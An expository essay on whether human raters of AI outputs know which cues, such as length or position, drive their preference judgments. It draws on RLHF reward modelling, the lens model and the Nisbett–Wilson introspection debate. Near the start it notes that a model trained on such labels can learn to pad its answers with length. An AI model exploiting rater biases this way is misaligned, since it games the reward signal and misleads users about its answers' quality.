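# Do human raters know which cues drive their judgments of AI outputs?

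## What it means for a rater to know the cues behind a judgment

Companies that build AI systems pay large numbers of raters, people who judge AI outputs for training or evaluation. Usually, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The resulting preference label records which answer the rater picked, but not why. The label is the same whether the rater liked that answer's accuracy, its length, its confident tone or some mixture of these.

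Some projects also collect raters' reasons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, raters wrote a short justification for each preference, averaging 215 characters. A keyword count linked 49.4% of the justifications to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to verbosity. These figures show which reasons raters gave, but their choices may have had other causes. This matters because developers train models on the choices. If raters favour long answers without knowing it, a model trained on their labels can learn to write long answers, and interviewing the raters will not reveal the cause. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists several such biases, including a preference for answers that agree with the user, and notes that they often fall outside the criteria people think to give raters.

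### How developers use human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for each answer. Developers most often fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

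P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice, averaged over all the pairs, so that chosen answers come to score above rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

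Much of what a rater could convey never reaches the reward model. Lambert notes that some early projects let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to a binary signal. The preferred answer also isn't necessarily right, since both answers in a pair may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The formula treats that preference exactly as it would one based on accuracy.

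In red-teaming, people try to make a system produce harmful or forbidden output so that developers can find its weaknesses before others do. The attacker decides what to try and often judges whether the attack worked. Other raters may read the exchange and score how harmful the reply was. Developers use these scores to decide which failures to fix and to train filters. Like a preference, a harm score can depend on surface features. For example, a crude word may alarm a rater more than usable instructions written in a calm tone.

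Debate is a proposed method for judging AI answers to questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge, who may know far less about the subject, decides which side won. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, which would give the honest side an advantage and make the verdict usable as a training signal. This depends on judges responding more to the merits of an argument than to its fluency or to who spoke last.

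### Cues, perceived attributes and judgments

Psychologists have a standard model of how people judge what they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a weather forecaster who must infer tomorrow's temperature from today's readings. Tomorrow's temperature is the criterion, and the readings are cues, each an imperfect guide to it. A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it relates to the criterion, and cue utilisation is how strongly the cue relates to the person's judgment. A person who relies on the cues that are related to the criterion will tend to judge well.

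Egon Brunswik developed the model to study perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the study Hammond drew on, by a student named Todd. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between estimates and measured IQ was 0.47. Hammond then fitted a linear equation with four cues to each clinician's judgments of half the patients, and it predicted the same clinician's judgments of the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. Although the equations described the clinicians' judgments well, Todd found that the clinicians could not accurately state the weights they had given to the cues.

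In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) apply this framework to AI answers and distinguish cues from perceived attributes. A cue is an observable property of an output, such as its word count, a bulleted list or a confident phrase. A perceived attribute is a quality, such as helpfulness or accuracy, that the rater infers from cues. The rater's overall judgment draws on these perceived attributes.

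A rater who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be correct that the answer seemed informative and that this impression settled the choice. But the impression may have come from the answer's length, and the rater could be unaware of this and sincerely deny that length mattered. In PRISM, a public dataset of AI ratings, people did tend to see longer answers as more factual. A rater can therefore know which perceived attribute led to a choice without knowing which cue created that perception. For training, it is more urgent to know the cue, because a model can add words without adding information.

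Relying on length is not necessarily a mistake, since length may be a fair sign of informativeness in some tasks. Many ratings also have no criterion to check against. For example, no later event settles which of two poems was better. In such cases, researchers model only the rater's side of the lens model, which can show which cues a rater uses but not whether the rater should use them.

### A linear choice model, with an invented example

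*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) writes the Bradley–Terry model in a form that makes the link to this psychology plain: the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their rewards. If a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its properties, then

logit P(A) = w₁ × (difference in property 1) + w₂ × (difference in property 2) + …

where the logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), and each difference is A's value minus B's. An analyst who has many of a rater's choices can estimate the w's. These are fitted weights, and psychologists call the method policy capturing. The weights that the rater claims to use are stated weights. Self-insight is the degree to which the two match.

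Here is an invented example. A rater claims to weigh only accuracy. An analyst collects several hundred of the rater's choices, has an independent checker score every answer for accuracy, counts the words, puts both measures on a common scale, and obtains

logit P(A) = 0.5 × accuracy difference + 0.9 × length difference

Suppose A is one unit more accurate than B and one unit shorter. The logit is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so A wins about 40% of the time. The rater who cares only about accuracy picks the less accurate answer in about three in five such pairs. A would win about 62% of the time if the answers were equally long, and about 80% if A were one unit longer.

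In that last kind of pair, the rater's choices mostly agree with the rater's stated rule. A rater who saw few other pairs could look back on a long run of accurate choices and sincerely believe that accuracy had driven them. An analyst has a similar problem, because a regression cannot reliably separate the effects of two properties that nearly always rise together. Only pairs in which the two properties favor different outputs can reveal a mismatch between the stated rule and the cue behind the choices.

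Machines can also make the right choice on the wrong basis. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) uses the same additive form to compare the cue weights of language models with those of a court and a bank, because two decision-makers can reach the same verdict while weighing the evidence differently. In the credit task, the models had similar accuracy although their approval rates for the same applicants ranged from 5.5% to 68%.

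A fitted weight is a statistical summary, so an equation that predicts a rater's judgments well does not show that the rater reaches them by adding up weighted cues. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if cues combine in some other way, the importance of a single cue may be difficult or impossible to assess. Hammond once said that clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to multiple regression, but he later called that emphasis a sin.

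### Three tests of self-insight

The most direct test compares the weights people say they give to cues with the weights fitted to their decisions. Dhami and Mumpower describe a study in which 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical cases. The cases varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community, and the judges afterwards ranked the cues by importance. Seven cases were duplicates, which let the researchers check whether each judge decided the same case the same way twice. They kept another seven out of the fitting to test the model on new decisions. In such studies, people typically use fewer cues than are available, about three on average.

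The result of such a comparison depends partly on how the researcher asks. Reilly and Doherty showed participants a set of policies, each written out as cue weights, and asked them to pick out their own. Participants were quite successful, although studies that ask people to state their weights often find poor agreement. A rater who cannot state the right weights may therefore know more than their answer shows. In the bail study, the researchers chose the nine cues and wrote the cases around them, but a free-text AI output has no fixed list of cues, so the analyst may leave out the one that drove the judgment.

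Another approach is to change one cue. Researchers might show some raters an answer full of hedges and others the same answer without them, compare the ratings, and then ask the raters whether the phrasing influenced them. Because the researchers made the change themselves, they have much stronger grounds for calling its effect causal than a regression gives. But the comparison usually measures the effect on the group, not on each rater. If the change swayed 20 raters in 100, the other 80 would be right to deny any influence, but researchers couldn't tell from the averages which raters those were. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1977, shoppers explained their choices among identical stockings.

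Researchers can also describe the task to people who never did it, ask them which cues would sway a rater, and compare their guesses with the raters' own accounts. If the guesses are as accurate as the accounts, the accounts give no evidence that raters have private access to how they judged. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the psychologists behind the stocking experiment, argued that people explain their judgments with plausible theories of what should have mattered, and that their explanations are accurate when the theory happens to be correct. A rater who says "accuracy mattered most" might be right for this reason alone, and so match the fitted weights well while knowing nothing that a stranger would not guess. A correct report is useful to a developer wherever the knowledge came from, but there is little reason to pay raters for explanations that strangers could supply equally well.

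Recording what raters look at can show which cues they noticed, but not how those cues affected their judgments. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds data on reading behaviour to preference labels. In one of its examples, about flavourings for beef patties, the rater focused on an odd phrase about mayonnaise as a weapon, which appeared in the answer they chose. The rater evidently noticed the phrase, but we can't tell from the gaze data whether it counted for the answer, against it or not at all.

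### Four explanations of a mismatch

When the weights a rater reports differ from those fitted to their judgments, the rater may lack insight into what drove the judgments. For example, length may have made an answer seem informative before the rater began to reason about it, and the rater then drew on common sense to explain the judgment. According to Chen and colleagues, if this account is right, the gap should remain even when researchers measure attributes as raters perceive them and each rater's judgments are reliable. If better measurement closes the gap, the gap was not good evidence that the rater lacked insight.

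Text proxies, which are computed measures that stand in for an attribute, may also miss what the rater means. For "factual and informative", Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words per hundred words. A rater who values facts has no particular reason to reward capital letters, so a fitted weight near zero on that count is weak evidence about the rater's self-knowledge. In PRISM, stated priorities did correspond to ratings once the researchers replaced the proxies with other people's perceptions of the models. Raters' reports can also be mismeasured. The keyword count in *HelpSteer3-Preference* treats a word such as "accurate" as a mention of correctness but misses reasons phrased in other ways, so its percentages probably understate how often raters raised each concern.

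Judgments can also be inconsistent or depend on context. People often judge the same cues differently when they see them again, and in policy-capturing studies that repeat cases, a person's two sets of answers have generally correlated only moderately. Some preferences are constructed, meaning that a person forms them while answering the question rather than retrieving them from memory, so the form of the question can change them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found inconsistencies between ratings of single answers and rankings of pairs. Raters who ranked pairs wrote about differences, such as the losing answer being "a bit unnatural", while raters who scored answers one at a time mostly wrote about what made each one good. Different people did the two tasks, so this does not show that any one person changed criteria, but it suggests that the two formats bring different considerations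 to mind.

Context can produce a mismatch even in a perfectly consistent rater. Suppose the invented rater above gives length a weight of 1.8 when a request calls for detail and zero when it calls for a quick fact. Across an even mixture of these requests, the analyst might well report a weight near 0.9, which the rater never applied. If the rater said "length matters only when I need detail," the statement would be right, but the single coefficient would make it look wrong.

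The remaining explanation is that raters know which cues they used but are reluctant to report them. A rater may know that they chose the longer answer because reading it closely was too much trouble. Paid raters work under instructions, and some can lose the work if their judgments diverge from the employer's, so they have a motive to name the approved criteria. Tomassetti, Dalal and Kaplan, writing in the Brunswik Society newsletter (2022), argue that policy capturing resists faking better than more traditional self-report. That is an advantage if the aim is to learn what drives ratings, but it also means that a gap between the two methods can reflect a lack of candour rather than a lack of insight. A researcher who wants to separate the two has to make honest answers safe, for example by collecting them anonymously.

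### When a rater's ignorance matters

How much this should worry a developer depends on why the rater's judgment counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have, and ignorance of cues has quite different consequences in each.

Raters may serve as extensions of the designers, applying the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers. On this view, designers are free to overrule a rater who has unknowingly rewarded length. They can look for the problem by comparing the rater's labels with their own, but the comparison won't reveal it if they also favor length without noticing.

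Raters' judgments may instead serve as evidence, either about facts or about a community's standards. Unreported cues do the most harm when the question is one of fact, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose of a medicine. Adding more raters helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If raters share a weakness for confident wording, they will tend to make the same mistake, and a larger panel will only make the wrong verdict look more certain. When the question is about a community's standards, though, designers may need to know about the unexamined reactions themselves. If people in that community take offence at a blunt phrase, a rater's reaction to it is useful evidence whether or not the rater can explain it.

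Raters may instead have authority, as a representative group whose decision counts because of who they are. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Voters keep their vote even if they misunderstand their own motives, and likewise the raters' decision still counts if they don't know which cues drove it. But it may count for less if they would disown it on learning that the length of an answer had determined it.

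Coyne finds that real projects often mix these roles, and that telling raters to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves them unsure whose standard to apply. Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate judgments and designing each one for its own purpose. A rater's unnoticed liking for a warm tone does little damage when the rater is judging which tone an assistant should have, because the designers can overrule it. But the same liking can let an error through when the rater is judging a dose, because the designers may know no more about it than the rater does.

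## The 1977 stocking experiment and the dispute over introspection

Much of the modern dispute over whether people can report the causes of their choices goes back to a consumer survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Interviewers in a shop showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, or roughly 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur between 1 and 2% of the time.

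The interviewers then asked for reasons, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman".

The researchers found this effect by accident, while trying without success to influence choices through the smell of the garments. In a companion survey, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also tended to favour those further to the right. This preference isn't universal, though. According to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, a replication by Kühberger and colleagues had mixed results, and people choosing among similar pictures or packets of chewing gum have tended to favour the middle.

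### Causes that people missed and causes they invented

The stocking survey was one of a series of small studies. In another, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence later answers. A student who had learned "ocean–moon" was more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

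Many of those answers may have been true. If 10% of students say Tide without any cue, about half of the cued students who said it would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. Their better evidence comes from asking students directly about the word pairs. About a third then said the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports bore little relation to the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others up to 2.4 times as many students reported one as the researchers estimated had been influenced.

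People also credited causes that had almost no effect. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies omitted a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts changed the scene's average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted that it would have. A rater who praises an answer for its vivid example could be making the same mistake.

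*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the study closest to the problem of perceived attributes. Students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. When asked about causes, students who had seen the cold version said that these irritating traits had made them like him less. Since only his manner differed between the films, the experiment suggests that disliking him made the traits seem irritating. Likewise, a rater may find an answer clear because they like it, then give its clarity as the reason they liked it.

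We can't infer from these failures how often people are wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The researchers were themselves poor at predicting which cues would matter. Most of the cues they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did.

### Participants compared with observers

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment in which people should be right about some judgments and wrong about others. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her.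 Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then reported how each fact had affected each judgment. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked that person.

Nisbett and Wilson report how closely the participants' average reports followed the actual effects of the five facts, and how closely they followed the observers' average guesses:

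| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Participants were very accurate about what affected their judgments of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people share a clear idea of what signals intelligence, and good credentials fit it. For the other three judgments, the participants' reports were close to useless and resembled the guesses of the observers, who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that researchers test awareness by comparing participants' reports with observers' guesses, rather than by accuracy alone.

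The coefficients are less reliable than they look. Each is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so a single odd value can change it a lot. Averaging also removes the differences between participants that would best reveal self-knowledge. If one participant marked the applicant down for the spilled coffee and said so, while another ignored it and said so, both would have reported correctly, but the averages would not show it.

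### The theory and its prediction for raters

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a response by judging how plausible it is that a particular stimulus would cause it, not by remembering how they arrived at it. These judgments rest on beliefs that people mostly share with others in their culture. Some of the beliefs are explicit rules, such as stopping when the light changes. Others are unspoken assumptions, or come from noticing which things tend to occur together. A report will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible factors that had no effect, and wrong when the real cause seems an unlikely reason for the response.

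According to the theory, people have private knowledge of what they were paying attention to, what they felt and what they intended, and they may also know about their own unusual reactions. But on this account they cannot observe one thing causing another in their minds.

People should find it especially hard to report the causes that Nisbett and Wilson called the mechanics of judgment, an idea they credit to the psychologist Amos Tversky. These causes include an item's position, its place in a series and its contrast with whatever came just before. A shopper can more easily believe that a stocking is better because of its knit than because of its place on the table.

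The theory predicts that raters of AI outputs will readily cite accuracy and helpfulness, whether or not these drove the choice, because both are obvious reasons to prefer an answer and the employer's guidelines probably name them. Raters should almost never volunteer an answer's position on the screen as a reason, and should deny its influence when asked. The prediction for length is less clear, because everyone knows that an answer can be padded or thin, and many of the justifications in *HelpSteer3-Preference* mentioned verbosity. The theory suggests that raters will mention length when it fits a respectable complaint and leave it out when a long answer simply impressed them. They should also leave omissions out of their reasons, since people rarely cite things that didn't happen. A missing warning, for example, may lower a rating without being mentioned.

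Even a good match between stated and fitted weights would not convince Nisbett and Wilson that people have self-insight. Clinicians and stockbrokers showed some in the policy-capturing studies of the time, but they had formally studied how to weigh the evidence and might have been reciting what they had learned. Nisbett and Wilson proposed asking people for their weights before they saw any cases, or asking what weights a typical colleague would use. A developer could likewise ask raters for their weights after they read the guidelines but before they see any answers. If these weights predict the fitted weights as well as weights stated after rating do, the later statements add no information about how the raters judged.

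### Did the interviewers ask about the right cause?

According to the best-known objection to the stocking study, shoppers did favour the right, but their reports may still have been correct. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), credit this objection to Smith and Miller, who replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). Shoppers examined the stockings from left to right, and a shopper might have followed the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one". Because the pairs were identical, that shopper would have preferred each new pair to the one before and chosen the pair at the far right. The shopper would have been comparing quality, and so would have been right to give quality as the reason and to deny that position was one. Newell and Shanks compare the shopper to someone who views apartments from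 Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where we wouldn't say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the choice.

Newell and Shanks say a fair test of awareness has to cover information that affected the decision. It should also be given soon after the decision, provide good cues for remembering, and avoid distortions such as the wish to look sensible. The stocking interview was prompt, but it may have failed on the last point as well, since Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid seeming foolish.

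This is a strong argument against treating the stocking choices as proof of an unconscious influence, though it assumes a rule that the interviewers never asked about. It also helps little if someone wants to use the choices, because a shopper following the rule would have picked a different pair if the interviewer had reversed the row, and would have given quality as the reason both times. A developer who trains a model on choices like these gets labels that depend on the order of presentation, whichever account is right.

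In a commentary published alongside Newell and Shanks's paper, the philosopher Louise Antony objects to the use of identical items. If no pair is better than another, any reason a shopper gives must be wrong, so the set-up encourages confabulation, a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that does not describe its real cause. Antony compares this to judging colour vision in dim light, because introspection may work well when there is a reason to find.

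Antony's point means that the stocking experiment is not evidence about ordinary, reasoned choices. It is a much weaker objection to the Nisbett and Bellows experiment, where participants had a file full of relevant facts, or to choice blindness experiments, where people defend an option they did not choose. It also implies that a rater's explanation of a judgment about AI outputs deserves the least trust when two answers are nearly equal, and somewhat more when one has an obvious fault. Antony grants that a fair test would be hard to design, because the experimenter would need to know the person's real reason. Later experiments on choices among homes and films attempt something close to such a test.

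### Do people know more than observers?

Other critics challenged the comparison with observers. This comparison matters more to the general thesis because it supports the claim that people have no special access to the causes of their judgments. Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had stated the thesis in a way that no result could refute.

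Agreement between participants and observers is ambiguous, as Adair and Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981). A driver who remembers braking for a red light will give the same explanation as a stranger who guesses the reason. Newell and Shanks also point to studies from the 1980s in which participants did better than observers. If those results hold, the claim that participants never know more than observers is too strong.

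People can also report accurately because they used a causal theory to make the judgment. Beauvois and Cambon (1997) followed up the Nisbett and Bellows experiment and found that participants' reports matched the actual effects when they had read the material to memorise it. Their analysis suggested that these participants had probably used causal theories to make their judgments. A rater who works through a checklist might report accurately for the same reason.

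### Which reports deserve trust

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replaced the question of whether people have access to their thinking with a model of what they can report. People can report information they attended to and still hold in short-term memory. Talking aloud during a task therefore gives the best reports, and a specific question immediately afterwards can also work. A general question after many trials encourages people to infer an answer. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants stated their rule before placing each card, and their placement differed from what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

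By this standard, participants could not have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory. A student who read one version of the Updike scene could not remember how a different version would have felt. Ericsson and Simon also attribute inaccurate reports to delay, but delay explains little of the stocking result, since the interviewers asked shoppers for their reasons as soon as they announced a choice.

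Ericsson and Simon's model narrows the general thesis but does not show that reports about position are valid. If a shopper never attended to position, their model also implies that the shopper has nothing to report about it, and they say that Nisbett and Wilson's account of when reports are valid is consistent with their own. The same limit would apply to a rater thinking aloud. The rater can voice a thought such as "This one also covers side effects," which a developer can use, but may have no such thought to voice if the answer seemed thorough only because it was long.

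Better questioning uncovers more self-knowledge in tasks where people judge many cases from a list of cues. Newell and Shanks describe 13 stockbrokers whose stated cue weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgments. But they also describe doctors who made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients and, ten months later, tried to pick out their own fitted weights from charts of 12 sets. The doctors' three best guesses included their own set 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. In an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues, people rated how much they relied on each cue at every prediction, and these ratings correlated strongly with the fitted weights.

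Lagnado's result is hard for Nisbett and Wilson to explain because participants learned the task in the laboratory, where common beliefs about what ought to matter would help less. But participants may have reported how well each cue predicted the outcome, which they had been learning, rather than how much they relied on it. Newell and Shanks recognise that people can confuse the two. These tasks also named the cues for participants, while a rater reading free text would have to work out that length or tone was a cue.

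Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence and that, given how the mind is organised, people's knowledge of their own thinking is likely to have gaps. The evidence on repeated judgments shows that self-insight can be well above zero, but it does not show that people would notice a cue nobody had named for them.

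*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning and memory. On this view, a shopper could be aware of deciding without knowing what caused the decision, so the shoppers' failure to name position as a cause would not count against introspection. This defence may well save introspection as a philosophical notion, but a developer interviewing raters wants to know the causes, and it gives no more reason than the original attack did to expect that raters can name them.

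### Position in ratings of AI answers

We can't infer from the stocking result whether raters favour the first answer or the second, even though a preference task is much like the stocking task. Position effects vary with the material, a pair of answers has no middle position, and reading two pages of text is quite different from glancing along a row of stockings.

Preference data can answer this if the developer records the order in which each rater saw the answers. The analyst adds a constant to the Bradley–Terry model:

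logit P(first answer wins) = b + (r_first − r_second)

Here b is the fitted weight of being shown first, and a negative value favours the second answer. If b is 0.4, the first of two equally good answers wins about 60% of the time. If the first answer is already two points better, the same b raises its chance of winning only from 88% to 92%. Position would therefore affect results most in close pairs, where, by Antony's argument, there is the least reason to trust raters' explanations. Shuffling the order keeps position from consistently favouring one system, but position still adds noise to the labels. If one system's answers always come first, the analyst cannot separate b from a real difference in quality.

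The value of b cannot show whether raters know about the effect. Researchers would have to ask them, and the dispute over the stockings suggests how. Immediately after a choice, they could ask the rater whether position mattered, which answer they read first, and whether they kept the later one unless it was worse. They could estimate b for each rater by showing that person many pairs twice, in opposite orders and some time apart. They could also compare the rater's account with the guesses of people who had never done the task.

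Nisbett and Wilson thought that position effects depend on people not knowing about them, because people who knew would try to correct for them. Researchers could test this by warning half the raters about the effect and checking whether b moves towards zero in that group. The warning might fail, since a rater who believes that position matters may not know how much to adjust a particular choice, and some might overcorrect. If it worked, developers could reduce the bias by telling raters about it, even if raters never noticed it themselves.

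## Choices among homes, films and transplant patients: how accurate self-reports can be

The shoppers at the stocking table had to think of position themselves before they could report it, whereas in most policy-capturing studies the researcher supplies a list of cues. Even with such a list, experts had a reputation for reporting their weights badly. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971 and found "serious discrepancies between subjective and computed relative weights". John and Edwards (1978) quote this conclusion in order to dispute it in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*.

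People often overstated how much minor cues affected their judgments. In one study that John and Edwards describe, participants judged the growth prospects of underdeveloped countries from four facts about each. They claimed to weigh the four fairly evenly, but in a regression far fewer facts had significant weights than they said they had used. An AI rater who does the same might list accuracy, tone and structure as reasons when accuracy alone determined nearly every choice.

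### Two stockbrokers and two measures of importance

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, tested two young stockbrokers. One of them, Broker A, chose 11 facts needed for a recommendation, such as a company's dividend yield and the trend in its trading volume. Slovic gave each fact two values, either high and low or up and down. Covering every combination would have taken 2,048 companies, so he used a balanced set of 128. These were enough to estimate the effect of each fact and of many pairs, provided that more complicated combinations mattered little. The brokers rated all 128 companies at home over three weeks, then divided 100 points among the facts according to how much each had influenced them.

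Broker A had given an elaborate reason for including every fact, but only six of the 11 had a significant effect of their own on A's ratings. The points A assigned afterwards were still extremely close to the fitted weights, while Broker B's were less accurate.

Both results depend on how one measures importance. Slovic's first measure was how far the average rating shifted when a fact changed value. The other was the share of the variation in ratings that the fact accounted for, which grows with the square of that shift. The difference is large, as an invented broker with three facts shows:

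| Fact | Shift in rating | Share of total shift | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 3 points | 50% | 64% |
| Yield | 2 points | 33% | 29% |
| Volume | 1 point | 17% | 7% |

If this broker gives the facts 50, 33 and 17 points, the report is exactly right by the first measure. By the second, it gives volume more than twice its actual importance. The reports of both of Slovic's real brokers matched the shifts far better than the shares of variation. John and Edwards also cite a 1976 experiment in which Brehmer and Qvarnström told participants the correct ratio of two weights and had them apply it. The participants' judgments showed that they understood a weight as the size of a shift. The researchers' choice of statistic therefore probably produced some of the overstatement of minor cues. Counting significant cues has a different weakness, because a small but real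 effect can easily miss statistical significance when a person has made few judgments.

Experience may matter too. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, studied the 13 stockbrokers whose stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.34. They gave business students the same task, and John and Edwards report a correlation of 0.79 for the students. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate a stock, while the brokers did it more or less automatically. If so, raters might get worse at explaining their judgments as they get quicker at making them. But both correlations compare group averages, so they don't show how accurately any one broker or student reported their own weights.

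In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty asked people to recognise their weights, so participants did not have to state them as numbers. To succeed as they did, participants also had to know something about how their own judgments differed from other people's, so a theory that everybody shares would not have been enough.

However, failing to recognise a policy is weak evidence of never having known it. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from among their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising policies they had stated themselves than policies the researchers had fitted to their prescribing. The doctors must have known their stated policies at the time, so those who failed to recognise a fitted policy may also have known it and then forgotten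 it, or may have found the profiles hard to read.

### A hundred choices among homes or films

The most thorough recent test is in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic, or the quality of a film's plot and dialogue. The homes were hypothetical, but the films were real, and participants later had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen.

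The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not mention that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated on a 100-point scale how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how closely each matched what they had done.

The shortcuts matter because the researchers could not assume that everyone weighed every attribute. In the standard model, a person values each option at the weighted sum of its attributes and chooses between the two as in the Bradley–Terry model, with one extra parameter for how reliably the person picks the option with the higher value. But some people decide on a single attribute and ignore the rest. Others give equal weight to the several attributes they care about. People may also note only which option is better on each attribute, so that a home ten square feet larger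 gets as much credit as one a thousand square feet larger. The full weighted sum, these shortcuts and their combinations make six possible methods.

Morris and colleagues fitted all six methods to each participant's choices with a procedure that penalises needless flexibility. They then averaged the resulting weights, giving more influence to the methods that better explained that person's choices. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose rules they knew, it found the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

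Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum, whereas researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had generally assumed that everybody did. That assumption could make people look less self-aware than they were. For example, someone might count size, kitchen and traffic equally and ignore the other six attributes. The standard model, fitted to 100 of this person's choices, might by chance give the three attributes weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 and the other six small nonzero weights. If the person then correctly reported three equal weights and six zeros, a researcher would count every difference from the fitted weights as an error in the report.

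For each participant, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine fitted weights. The averages were high:

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without single-attribute choosers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Three most heavily weighted attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
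| Reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Someone who used a single attribute could score close to 1.0 just by naming it. About half the participants in the home studies chose this way, compared with 15% in the film study, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. The row for the three most heavily weighted attributes shows that the result also didn't come mainly from people knowing which attributes they had ignored.

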